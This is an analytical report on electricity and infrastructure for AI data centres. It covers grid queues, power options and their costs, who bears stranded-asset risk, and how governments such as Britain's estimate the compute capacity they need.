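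Power is the other limit. At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The war could also affect data centres elsewhere, because Gulf states help to pay for them. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the worldwide build-out but could disrupt Gulf investment in it.

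The UAE is better protected by owning both a campus at home and stakes in American data centres than by owning only one of them. Iranian drones can't reach the American data centres, but the UAE's stakes in them are subject to American law. The campus at home is subject to Emirati law but within the drones' range.

### Japan's 20 GW

On 8 December 2026 Japan's government announced a draft plan to add more than 20 GW of data-centre capacity for AI by fiscal 2035, which ends in March 2036. The plan would add more than 10 GW of this by fiscal 2031, compared with the 3 to 4 GW of data centres Japan has today, according to AsiaOne's *Japan targets 20 GW of new AI data centre capacity by 2035* (2026). The government also wants about 30 GW of supporting power infrastructure by fiscal 2035. It has not yet decided how much public money to spend.

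At today's costs, 20 GW of data centres would cost about $760 billion. That is about a quarter of the $2.97 trillion in public and private investment that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wants across strategic industries by fiscal 2040. The $760 billion includes only one set of chips, and owners would have to replace the earliest ones before 2035.

What Japan would get for this money depends on how much other countries build. Its 20 GW would be 6% of the world's AI data-centre capacity in 2035 if the total is 330 GW, and 3% if it is 700 GW. If the total is only 120 GW, Japan would have 17% and may have trouble finding customers for all of it.

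Electricity supply may be the first limit on building AI data centres in Japan. Many of the country's nuclear reactors are still offline, and in some areas a grid connection takes several years. Residents around Tokyo, where most of the data centres are, object to the noise, the diesel generators and the size of the buildings. Japan's advantage over the Gulf is political stability, which investors may value more after the events of March.

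### Does hosting lock in a position?

A cluster of chips does badly on the first two tests for lock-in, because the chips age quickly and others can buy the same ones. Whenever the chips need replacing, the owner can leave or ask the host for better terms.

A site with a large grid connection does much better. The connection can outlast both the chips and the tenant, and a rival may wait years for its own, up to seven in parts of Germany and ten in the Netherlands.

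The third test, whether one data centre makes the next one easier to build, is harder to judge. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that data centres attract skilled people, whose discoveries attract more investment. But they also cite Frankfurt, where the many ordinary data centres have used up grid capacity, making Germany a worse place to build new ones for AI. In the US state of Virginia, long the centre of the industry, legislators have proposed blocking further construction. A host can keep existing data centres from hindering new ones only if its grid grows along with them.

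The grid connection is the part of a data centre that lasts, so its terms are the best place for a government to set out what it wants in return. The government could require the operator to reserve some capacity for public services in an emergency, or to hand the connection to another company if the data halls stand empty. It has the most bargaining power before it approves the connection.

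## Which energy investments hold their value if AI forecasts are wrong?

If AI demand falls short of forecasts, a transmission line that also serves towns, factories and wind farms keeps most of its value, while a gas plant that supplies a single data centre and has no grid connection may lose nearly all of its value. The fastest way to power a site is often one of the riskiest investments, but data centres that agree to use less power at peak hours can connect to the grid sooner and need less new equipment.

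### What stands between a site and its electricity?

A developer first asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection. Engineers simulate the grid with the new data centre on it, look for lines and transformers that would overload, and send the developer a priced list of upgrades. The utility then has to order the equipment and build the upgrades. The data centre also needs someone to generate its power, and new power plants wait in a separate queue.

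That queue held 2,061 GW of American power plants and batteries at the end of 2025, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures published by the American Public Power Association. The median wait fell from 5.5 years for plants that opened in 2025 to 4.8 years for those that opened in the first half of 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). One reason is that most grid operators now study projects in groups, so one developer's withdrawal no longer forces them to redo the studies of everyone behind it.

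The length of a grid-connection queue is a poor guide to what companies will build. Only 13% of the generating capacity that joined American queues between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025. More than 40% of projects drop out even after signing a connection agreement.

Requests from data centres are probably just as unreliable, because developers often apply in several places for one project. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by the head of the Texas grid operator, reports that large users were seeking 474 GW of connections in the state in June 2026, about 90% of it for data centres. The Texas grid's record demand is 85.5 GW. Yet the operator's preliminary forecast in April put peak demand in 2032 at 368 GW, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. A utility that built for that forecast would have to more than quadruple the system in six years.

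Texas is now studying its requests together, in a first group called Batch Zero. By a preliminary count in July, about 205 GW qualified, still 2.4 times the record peak demand. The grid operator, ERCOT, checks a sample of projects for evidence such as land agreements and equipment orders, and each developer must post security of $50,000 per megawatt. For a one-gigawatt site, that is $50 million, or about 0.1% of the cost of building it. This will discourage speculators with no money, but not a large company that wants to hold several sites as options. The transmission plan for the whole batch is due in autumn 2027, according to ERCOT, and the study will allocate power for each year from 2028 to 2032.

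Equipment also takes years to arrive. American buyers waited only months for a large transformer in 2020. By 2024 they waited two to four years, and one factory quoted five, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by NIAC, a council that advises the US president. The largest units still take up to four years. Siemens Energy plans to open an American factory for large transformers in early 2027 and Hitachi Energy a bigger one by 2028, according to POWER magazine, so the shortage may ease about when today's orders arrive. A developer who finds a transformer sooner may still have to wait for switchgear, which took 44 weeks on average in 2025.

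Large gas turbines now take the longest to obtain. GE Vernova has 116 GW of orders and reservations and is offering delivery in 2031, according to Jaffe (2026). Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi have another 104 GW between them. GE Vernova plans to raise its output from 20 GW to 30 GW a year by 2030, but an analyst quoted by Utility Dive says it is still unclear whether it should. Some of GE Vernova's backlog consists of reserved factory slots, which customers might give up if AI demand weakened.

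### Which options can deliver before 2030?

In late 2024 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that on-site generation was the most viable way for the United States to power five-gigawatt clusters within five years, citing ten-year delays for new transmission lines and grid connections. The first American sites to use on-site gas have since started about a year earlier than those that waited for the grid. But their developers used turbines they could get quickly, and the IEA now doubts that on-site power is faster for data centres at scale.

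The IEA counts 47 GW of planned on-site gas projects for American data centres, of which about a fifth have begun clearing land or building. It expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres worldwide by 2030.

An isolated site needs spare turbines for breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. The IEA estimates that it must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. Small turbines derived from aircraft engines are the easiest to install quickly, and cost about $1,800 per kilowatt. For a site that draws one gigawatt:

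- 1.3 to 1.7 GW × $1,800 per kW ≈ $2.3 to $3.1 billion

That adds 6% to 8% to a $38 billion project, which many developers will accept to start a year earlier. But the electricity costs about $77 per megawatt-hour (MWh) before installation and maintenance. The turbines account for about $39 of that, assuming 50% spare capacity, a capital charge of 10% a year and 7,000 hours of use. Gas at $4 per million BTU adds roughly $38.

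In the table below, the cost ranges for solar, geothermal, large gas plants and new reactors are the investment bank Lazard's 2025 estimates of unsubsidised US costs. Other values without a cited source are planning conventions or calculations.

| Option | First power if ordered now | Cost | Working life | CO2 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible connection | 1–2 years where the grid has room outside peak hours | About $6 million a year in lost revenue for a 100 MW site | Length of the contract | Same as the grid |
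| Grid upgrades | 1–3 years for better use of existing lines, 4–8 for new ones | $2–4 million per km of new line | 40 years or more | Same as the grid |
| Solar with batteries | 1–3 years, plus any queue | $50–131 per MWh, with a few hours of storage | 30 years for panels, 15 for batteries | None |
| On-site gas, small turbines | 1–3 years | $80–100 per MWh | 20–25 years | 0.5–0.6 tonnes |
| Large gas plant | After 2031 | $48–109 per MWh | 25–40 years | About 0.4 tonnes |
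| Restarted reactor | 2027–2029 | Over $100 per MWh | 20 years or more | None |
| Geothermal | 2–5 years, in small amounts | $66–109 per MWh | 30 years | Almost none |
| New reactor | Early 2030s at best | $141–220 per MWh | 60 years | None |

The bottom of the range for large gas plants may already be too low. Construction costs have more than doubled since 2020, and an efficient new plant in Texas needs a contract at about $70 per MWh to attract lenders, according to Foley of Enverus, an energy-data company.

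Solar panels are quick to install, but running a data centre on solar alone requires many extra panels and large batteries. Panels in a sunny region produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so a steady 100 MW requires at least 400 MW of panels. It also requires 1,400 MWh of batteries to cover a 14-hour night, and a cloudy week would require extra capacity. Most developers would therefore combine solar with gas or a grid connection.

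Restarting a closed reactor is much faster than building one, but few closed reactors are in good enough condition. As of late 2025, Constellation planned to restart the 835 MW Crane plant in Pennsylvania in 2027, with Microsoft buying the power. A reactor in Iowa that will supply Google was due to restart in early 2029. Geothermal developers are starting small. Fervo Energy's first large plant, in Utah, was due to reach 500 MW by 2028.

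By the end of 2025, technology companies had signed or discussed deals for 45 GW of small modular reactors, which manufacturers intend to build largely in factories. The IEA expects the first of these to start operating only around 2030. A large programme of new reactors could contribute power by 2035 in China, but an American reactor that took as long as Vogtle 3 would miss that date.

### How much could flexible data centres help?

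Grids have to meet demand in the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, and much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. A data centre that cuts its demand in those hours can often connect without a new power plant. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the American grid could take 76 GW of new load this way if the new users cut their yearly consumption by an average of 0.25%.

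This costs the owner very little. A full 100 MW site earns about $2.4 billion a year at $10 per GPU-hour, so losing 0.25% of its output costs about $6 million, far less than a year's delay would cost. The owner may not lose any output, since batteries can power the site through a short peak. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030 anyway, mainly to smooth the rapid power swings of AI chips.

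The Duke estimate didn't include limits on local transmission lines, so a particular site may still need upgrades. Operators of hospital systems or live services may refuse to cut their load, and using diesel generators to fill the gap would pollute. Even so, the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that flexible connections and better use of existing lines could let up to 1,600 GW of projects connect, out of more than 2,500 GW stuck in queues worldwide.

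American rules are moving in this direction. Texas has created a connection route for large users who let the grid operator cut their power when local lines are full. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, has approved an interruptible service for large users in the Southwest Power Pool, a grid in the central states, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

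### Who pays if the data centres never arrive?

A stranded asset is one that loses its use before it has paid for itself. If a developer builds its own gas plant and the plant becomes stranded, the developer and its lenders take the loss. Turbines are easy to resell while manufacturers are booked until 2031, but an AI slump would make them harder to resell, because many would come onto the market at once just as demand fell.

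Regulated utilities can usually recover approved spending from all their customers. South Carolina households are still paying for two reactors that their utilities abandoned in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. By contrast, when the United States built far too many gas plants in the early 2000s, much of the excess came from independent companies. Several of these companies went bankrupt, so investors took most of the losses, and the plants later produced cheap power.

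Suppose a utility builds for 2 GW of data centres and only half of them arrive. It has spent $5 billion on gas plants and $1 billion on lines and substations. Repaying the $6 billion, with interest, profit and tax, costs 10% a year, or $600 million. The data centres that did not arrive would have paid half of that, $250 million for the plants and $50 million for the grid. The utility serves 2 million households, which bear half of any cost it spreads among its other customers.

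| Contract with the missing data centres | They still pay, per year | Other customers pay, per year | Cost per household, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum payment | $0 | $300 million | $75 |
| Minimum of 60% for plants and 85% for the grid | $192.5 million | $107.5 million | $27 |
| Minimum of 85% for everything | $255 million | $45 million | $11 |

The middle row uses terms that Virginia's regulator approved for Dominion Energy in November 2025. From January 2027, new customers of 25 MW or more must sign 14-year contracts with these minimum payments. The contracts are much shorter than the life of the assets. If the utility recovers its money over 30 years and never finds another use for the spare capacity, each household pays $2,250 without a contract and about $1,580 with one. The contract saves households only 30%, because they pay the full cost from year 15.

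If the utility sold the spare power for other uses and earned $100 million a year after paying for fuel, the cost without a contract would fall from $75 to $50 per household.

A contract also protects households only if the data-centre company signs it before the utility builds, and can still pay after a slump. A small developer may set up a separate company for each site and let any of them go bankrupt. Security of $50,000 per megawatt on the missing gigawatt would come to $50 million, which covers just two months of the $300 million a year. Utilities need a guarantee from a rich parent company or much more collateral.

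In Europe the cost would spread more widely. Hemmati, Oluleye and Charitopoulos (2026), in *Powering the Future of AI*, modelled the power systems of 33 countries and tested what happens if data-centre capacity shrinks between 2035 and 2045. About 40 GW more gas capacity remains in 2050 than if AI had kept growing, and electricity costs €2 to €4 more per MWh. Closing existing plants would lose money, so they keep running and less wind, solar and storage is built. A household that uses 3.5 MWh a year would pay €7 to €14 more. The model assumes planning only five years ahead, so better foresight would reduce the damage.

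### What do the new tariffs require?

The clearest evidence that minimum payments change developers' behaviour comes from Ohio. In July 2025 its regulator required large new data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests to the utility then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the developers who left may have had real projects, but a utility that had built for all 30 GW would have run a large risk of leaving much of that capacity unused.

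Federal rules are less settled. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or change their rules for large users, including how they stop costs from shifting to other customers. PJM, the largest operator, covers 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. It had proposed that large users without matching new generation lose power first. FERC rejected most of that plan on 9 October because it intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026).

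*DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy has asked for continuous tracking of which projects open, shrink or disappear, so that the grid operator PJM can charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible. Grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study new power plants and large users together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That would help planners match the two, but a faster review would not speed up turbine deliveries.

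### Can China's power surplus make up for weaker chips?

China added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with about 50 GW in the United States. Its coal and gas plants ran for only about half the hours in the year, so it could generate considerably more without building anything. It also has less efficient chips, and a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia gives a measure of the difference. The site has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026):

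- Huawei Horinger: 81,000 ÷ 170 ≈ 480 H100e per megawatt
- Nvidia H100: about 690
- Nvidia Rubin: about 3,500

Huawei's site therefore needs about seven times as much power as a new Nvidia site for the same rated compute. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 141,000 H100 equivalents on 351 MW in early 2028, which implies that its compute per megawatt will fall to about 400 H100 equivalents.

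China could still supply the electricity, but it is short of chips. Chips matching the 23 million H100e that Nvidia is making in 2026 would need about 48 GW of IT power at Horinger's efficiency. At 68% use, with a third more for cooling, they would consume about 380 terawatt-hours a year, less than 4% of China's electricity consumption. But Huawei will make only 880,000 H100e this year, which need less than 2 GW. Horinger has just 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

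China's surplus of electricity would matter much more if it obtained better chips, because it could connect them quickly, while American owners might have chips sitting unused for lack of electricity. China also risks less if AI disappoints, because its factories, electric cars and heating would use most of the new supply. The IEA projects that data centres will account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030, but nearly half of the growth in the United States. American utilities therefore have less new demand from other customers to use the added supply if data centres don't need it.

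### Why national totals hide local shortages

Data centres cluster where fibre, land and tax breaks are available, so one region can run short of electricity even when the country has plenty. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares projected data-centre demand in 2030 with each region's generating capacity and treats a ratio above 0.25 as high stress. Ireland approaches 0.5, Oregon exceeds 0.25 and Virginia is between 0.2 and 0.3. Texas and Japan stay below 0.1.

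The index is crude. Virginia imports a lot of power from its neighbours, so its own plants are only part of its supply. Japan's figure is low despite the crowding around Tokyo. Texas looks safe only if developers build a small fraction of what they have requested. One of the paper's authors also works for Meta, which builds data centres.

Clusters of data centres create a second danger because their equipment can react to a fault in the same way. In July 2024, about 60 data centres in northern Virginia switched to backup power at once after a fault on a transmission line. The grid lost 1,500 MW of demand within seconds, and operators had to cut generation to keep it stable. A slump in demand would also do the most harm where data centres are clustered, because one utility's customers would be left with most of the unused lines and power plants.

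### Ranking the investments

The table below ranks energy investments from most to least useful to the rest of the economy, relative to their cost, if AI demand fell short. The last three columns show how each investment does on the three tests for lock-in.

| Rank | Investment | Use without AI | Lasts | Hard to copy | Helps the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared lines, substations and transformers | Homes, industry, new power plants | Yes | Yes, because of permits and waiting times | Yes |
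| 2 | Flexible connections and software for existing lines | Any large user | Partly | No | Yes |
| 3 | Grid-connected solar and batteries | Saves fuel and covers evening peaks | Yes, except batteries | No | Slightly |
| 4 | Restarted reactors | Steady low-carbon power | Yes | Yes, few exist | No |
| 5 | Geothermal | Steady low-carbon power | Yes | Partly | Yes, as drillers gain experience |
| 6 | Grid-connected gas plants | Backup for wind and solar | Yes | Only while turbines are scarce | No |
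| 7 | New reactors | Steady low-carbon power, at a high price | Yes | Yes | Only in a series |
| 8 | On-site gas with no grid connection | Little, beyond resale | Partly | No | No |

Only shared grid upgrades clearly pass all three tests. New reactors can pass them in a country that keeps building the same design, as China does. A single reactor that falls years behind schedule is the most expensive mistake in the table, though a country that must replace coal plants anyway could reasonably rank reactors higher. Solar fails the second test but is still a sound purchase because it saves fuel no matter who uses the electricity.

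Location can make a large difference to how well an investment holds its value. A substation at the end of a private line is worth little once its data centre closes, but one beside a port or an industrial estate can supply another customer. On-site gas also holds its value better if the developer pays for a grid connection from the start, because the plant can then sell power or act as a reserve.

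## How can a government estimate the hardware its country will need?

Grid operators and ministries have to plan for data centres years before anyone knows how much AI their country will use. One of the most detailed attempts to estimate this is the compute evidence annex that Britain's DSIT published in July 2025, with modelling by McKinsey. Its medium forecasts of supply and demand for computing capacity in 2030 differ by only about 1 GW. Its best-known result, a possible shortfall of 5 GW, compares high demand with low supply.

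### How Britain arrived at a 5 GW gap

DSIT expects British demand for compute, measured as IT load, to rise from 1.8 GW in 2024 to 9.6 GW in 2035, with a low scenario of 7.4 GW and a high one of 13.6 GW. Ordinary computing takes 2.4 GW in all three scenarios, so AI accounts for the whole difference between them, and most of the total is inference. The public sector will need about 0.2 GW by 2030, mainly for health care. That is 20 times the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn, Britain's flagship public supercomputers.

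McKinsey built the demand forecast from separate parts:

- For businesses, it estimated how many firms in each industry would adopt generative AI and what they would spend, then converted the money into watts.
- For consumers, it multiplied the number of times a day people would use a model by the compute per use.
- For training, it started from the known costs of developers such as OpenAI and assumed that past growth continues.
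- For everything else, it used forecasts of chip shipments.

McKinsey's projections for the years after 2030 mostly extrapolate from global trends, so the 2035 figures add little evidence to the 2030 figures. Chip shipments are also an odd measure of demand while chips are scarce, because they depend on what factories can deliver rather than what customers would buy.

For supply, McKinsey counted planned data centres and added an estimate of what the largest hyperscalers would build in Britain. The annex gives two supply figures for 2030. One is 3.3 GW "without intervention". The other is 5.3 GW, on the medium path, which assumes that Britain resolves its delays in connecting data centres to the grid. Combining them with the three demand scenarios gives six possible gaps:

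| Demand in 2030 | Gap if supply is 3.3 GW | Gap if supply is 5.3 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Low, 5.1 GW | 1.8 GW | Surplus of 0.2 GW |
| Medium, 6.3 GW | 3.0 GW | 1.0 GW |
| High, 8.5 GW | 5.2 GW | 3.2 GW |

The headline figure of 5 GW is the largest in the table, though DSIT writes "up to" 5 GW and its methodology gives 3 GW as the gap that McKinsey expects. The same passage calls 3.3 GW the "base" supply, which is hard to reconcile with a medium path of 5.3 GW. It looks more like the low scenario, because growth at a constant annual rate from 1.8 GW in 2024 to that scenario's 5.4 GW in 2035 would reach about 3.3 GW in 2030.

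A minister deciding whether to speed up grid connections should know what supply would be without intervention, but that doesn't justify assuming high demand as well. The 2 GW difference between the two columns is more useful to the minister, because it is roughly what faster connections would add to supply at any level of demand.

### A national estimate that depends on a global one

McKinsey's *Data center demands* forecasts that the world will need 219 GW of data centres in 2030, 156 GW of it for AI. DSIT puts Britain's share of world capacity at 3% in 2024 and expects it to fall to 1.5% by 2030 without intervention. Three percent of 219 GW is 6.6 GW, close to the medium demand forecast, and 1.5% is 3.3 GW, the same as the supply forecast. So the 3 GW gap between demand and supply is about what Britain would lose if its share halved. A country can lose market share without its firms or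 hospitals running short of compute, because they can rent it abroad.

The accuracy of such an estimate also depends on the global forecast. In the annex, ordinary computing grows about 6% a year, which leaves roughly 4.5 GW of medium AI demand in 2030. World AI capacity that year could plausibly be between 80 and 370 GW. If British AI demand moved in proportion, it would be between 2.3 and 10.7 GW.

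The government's target is at least 6 GW of AI-capable capacity by 2030, a third more than that 4.5 GW. Other public bodies have used very different numbers. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which plans Britain's electricity system, forecast in 2025 that data centres of all kinds would have 5.2 GW of connected capacity in 2030, within a range of 3.7 to 6.3 GW. e-mc2.gr's *UK departments at odds over energy demands of AI datacentres* reports that the energy department had no separate forecast for data centres. It says the department referred researchers to its forecast for the whole commercial services sector, which grows by only 528 MW between 2025 and 2030.

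Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. DSIT counts IT load, while NESO counts connected capacity, which also covers cooling. On that basis, 5.2 GW of connections can support about 3.7 to 4.3 GW of computing equipment. That falls between DSIT's two supply figures, so the two bodies roughly agree on what Britain will build. NESO also expects data centres to use just over 20 TWh in 2030, an average of about 44% of their connected capacity.

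The Tony Blair Institute wants the National Energy System Operator (NESO) to build the demand estimate from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) into its national plans. It would be safer for NESO and DSIT to agree on definitions first and publish one range.

### Checking the units

DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* originally estimated that British AI would emit 0.025 to 0.142 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035. Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* challenged this estimate, and in April 2026 DSIT replaced it with 34 to 123 million tonnes over ten years, according to the annex's official list of changes (2026). Computer Weekly puts the revision at around 100-fold.

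A two-line calculation would have caught the mistake. In the high scenario, AI takes 11.2 GW in 2035. Suppose the equipment runs at 68% of capacity on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, the government's ceiling for 2030:

- 11.2 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.68 ≈ 67 TWh
- 67 TWh × 50 g per kWh ≈ 3.3 million tonnes

That is more than 20 times the original upper figure.

The corrected annex probably still contains a larger error. It puts AI's water use in 2035 at 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres a year. Removing 67 TWh of heat by evaporation alone would take about 0.1 trillion litres, a thousandth of the lower figure, so the unit should probably be litres.

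### An estimate from the bottom up

A government can check a consultant's forecast by making its own simple forecast from users, tasks and chips. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Processing one token takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each parameter (adjustable number) the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

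Take a country where 40 million people each give a chatbot ten tasks a day, at 2,000 tokens per task. Assume that demand at the busiest hour is twice the average, and that H100 chips achieve 10% of their rated speed:

1. 40 million × 10 × 2,000 = 8 × 10^11 tokens a day
2. 8 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^11 = 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP a day
3. 1.6 × 10^23 ÷ 86,400 seconds × 2 ≈ 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s at the busiest hour
4. 3.7 × 10^18 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 × 0.1) ≈ 19,000 chips
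5. 19,000 × 1,454 W ≈ 27 MW

One modest data centre can handle a whole nation's chatbot use. Each task takes about 0.8 watt-hours. *Green AI Carbon Optimizer* (Chen, Gao and Zou, 2026) lists a close figure, 0.84, for a light query to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 23.8 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, nearly 30 times as much.

Agents greatly increase the hardware needed. According to the annex, an answer delivered at 10 tokens a second comes to about 450 words a minute, and nobody reads much faster than that. An agent that reads files, writes code and checks its own work is not limited by human reading speed. Suppose 10 million workers each give agents 20 tasks a day, at 200,000 tokens per task. That is 50 times as many tokens as in the chatbot case, so with everything else unchanged it needs about 940,000 H100e and 1.4 GW.

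The weakest inputs are the tokens per task and the share of a chip's rated speed that real work achieves. If the first could be four times higher or lower and the second twice as high or low, the power needed is:

| Tokens per task | 20% of rated speed | 10% of rated speed | 5% of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.17 GW | 0.34 GW | 0.7 GW |
| 200,000 | 0.7 GW | 1.4 GW | 2.7 GW |
| 800,000 | 2.7 GW | 5.4 GW | 11 GW |

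Neither range is extreme, but one is 16-fold and the other fourfold, and because the errors multiply, the combined spread is 64-fold. Vanderbauwhede (2026) writes in *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres* that agents need thousands of times the resources of chatbots, but offers no measurement. Even a thousandfold increase, to 2 million tokens per task, would take 13.6 GW, as much as DSIT's high scenario for all British computing in 2035.

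A forecast of token use that ignores price can easily exceed what anyone would buy, so cost helps rule out some of the cases in the table. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the central case needs about $52 billion of investment, or $5,200 per worker. The most demanding case needs about $41,000 per worker, which employers would pay only if agents took over a large part of the job.

The power needed also depends on the chip. Nvidia's Rubin chips do more work per watt, and would cut the central case from 1.4 GW to about 0.3 GW. DSIT equates the public sector's 0.2 GW with 420 exaFLOPs (420 billion billion operations a second), but Rubin chips could deliver that from about 0.06 GW. A ministry that ordered 0.2 GW of Rubin chips would get more than three times the compute it planned for, and probably a much larger bill. It should state its requirement in H100 equivalents (H100e) and work out the power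 separately for each generation of chips.

Published models have the same weakness. Chen, Gao and Zou forecast the world's AI energy use in 2030 by estimating the energy for training, adding inference as a multiple of it, and then multiplying for data-centre overheads and for energy used elsewhere in the AI "ecosystem". In their moderate scenario inference takes 50 times as much energy as training, the ecosystem multiplier is 10, and the total is 134 TWh. Varying the first from 20 to 100 and the second from 5 to 20 changes the total from 28 to 530 TWh:

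(1 + 100) ÷ (1 + 20) × (20 ÷ 5) ≈ 19-fold

The paper's four scenarios run from 7 to 1,436 TWh even with both inputs fixed. An ecosystem multiplier of 10 means nine tenths of each total is energy used outside the data centres, and the paper gives no measurement to support that multiplier. A planner shouldn't use the moderate figure as a forecast, but the exercise shows which quantities to measure first.

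A government can measure the uncertain inputs to its estimate fairly cheaply. AI suppliers usually bill by the token, so departments could record how many tokens each kind of task takes. Public computing centres can log what share of their chips' rated speed they achieve on real work. If a year of such records narrowed both ranges to a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the spread in the hardware estimate would fall from 64-fold to about fivefold.

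### What must run at home?

Demand for hardware is the amount people and companies would use at the going price. A country needs much less than that within its borders, because most work can run elsewhere. Hugh Milward argued to a UK Parliament committee that training, running and fine-tuning a model use different kinds of capacity, and that Britain should work out what it needs to do before sizing its infrastructure. He added that even leading experts used the word "sovereign" in different senses.

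A planner can sort each kind of work by where it may run and what happens if foreign supply stops:

| Work | Where it can run | If foreign supply stops |
|---|---|---|
| Defence and intelligence analysis | At home | Must continue |
| Reading hospital scans | At home, if the law keeps the data there | Must continue |
| Drafting routine official letters | At home or in a trusted country | Can pause for weeks |
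| Consumer chatbots and most coding agents | Anywhere | Users wait or change provider |
| Training a model on public data | Wherever it is cheapest | Can pause |

The annex combines these categories in its headline gap. It concludes that existing data centres already meet "sovereign demand", yet warns that a shortage by 2030 could leave the National Health Service and national security without enough secure local capacity. That could happen only if other customers outbid them, since the whole public sector accounts for about 3% of demand in 2030 on the medium demand path. The medium supply path puts Britain's AI capacity at 0.5 GW in 2025, more than twice what the public sector is expected to need in 2030. Giving essential services a right to priority on existing machines might therefore protect them at much lower cost than building several gigawatts of new capacity.

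Alderson's *Is datacentre sovereignty really that important?* goes further, saying that only a "tiny sliver" of AI demand has to stay in the country and that the government could protect it with a rule about where its data may go. The public-sector figures support him. However, banks, power networks and telecoms companies also run services that must survive a cut-off, and the annex doesn't count them separately. Tone Langengen of the Tony Blair Institute told MPs that how much Britain needs at home is "really uncertain" (Environmental Audit Committee, *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK*, 2026).

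After estimating the capacity it needs for essential work, a government also has to allow for losing a site. Suppose half of the public sector's 0.2 GW, or 100 MW, supports work that must never stop. Two sites of 100 MW could each carry all of that work, but would require 200 MW in total. Three sites of 50 MW would give the same protection with 150 MW, because any two could carry the load. In normal times, the spare machines could do work that can be paused.

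### How good have past forecasts been?

Forecasters have overestimated how much electricity computers would use, and then underestimated it. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in *Forbes* that the internet economy would be using half of the American grid's power within a decade. By 2010 data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency expected data centres' annual use to pass 100 TWh by 2011, up from 61 TWh in 2006, but it levelled off at around 70 TWh because operators moved work into large, efficient cloud data centres and ran many more jobs on each server.

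Forecasters then treated the efficiency gains as permanent. In 2016 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that American data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, hardly more than in 2014. It later estimated that they had used 176 TWh in 2023, with AI servers responsible for much of the growth.

In each period, the forecasters extended a real trend but missed a change in another factor. The safest response is to forecast the amount of computing and the energy per unit of computing separately, with a range for each.

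Electricity companies have made costlier forecasting mistakes. American electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year for decades, enough to double it every ten years, and in the early 1970s utilities planned for this to continue. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell below 3% a year, which adds only about a third over a decade, and utilities later cancelled more than 100 nuclear reactors. Planners still face a wide range of estimates. Arka Chanda of the London School of Economics told the Environmental Audit Committee that the IEA's highest estimate of data-centre energy demand is seven times its lowest.

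### How much of the grid queue is real?

The queue of electricity users waiting to connect to Britain's grid grew from 41 GW to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem. About 315 data-centre projects account for 73 GW of the queue, more than Britain's peak demand of 45 GW.

Ofgem explains that many of these requests will never lead to a data centre, because joining the queue costs little and land with planning permission and a grid connection is worth far more than land without them. Some developers can make a good return by selling only one of their several sites. At least 9 GW of data-centre requests in the transmission queue began as battery projects. Even techUK, the industry's association, calls the queue "significantly inflated" in *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections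 queue* (2026).

Several figures help narrow down the 73 GW. Only 32% of data-centre projects in NESO's *Demand Call for Input*, a voluntary survey, had secured a customer. If those projects are of average size, they represent about 23 GW. Chanda, citing Ofgem, said that about 20 GW had reached some kind of final investment decision. Yet NESO forecasts 5.2 GW for 2030, only about 3 GW more than Britain has now. Many requests are for dates in the 2030s, so the later projects may still go ahead.

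Having a customer is an imperfect test, because some customers won't commit until a project has a firm connection date. If the grid operator demands a customer before it offers a date, sound projects could get stuck.

A data centre doesn't use its full capacity as soon as it is connected. Companies told NESO that demand takes seven years on average to build up after connection, and large sites may never reach full capacity. If use rises steadily over seven years, a 500 MW site connected at the start of 2028 would draw about 210 MW by the end of 2030.

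Ofgem proposes to make developers of data centres above 40 MW put up between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt, which they would get back when the site starts to draw power. For a 100 MW site, that is about £24 million to £71 million. At set stages, developers would also have to show evidence of a customer, equipment orders and finance. This would remove weak projects and give planners better information, since a developer who risks £24 million probably expects to build. Ofgem had planned to decide later in 2026.

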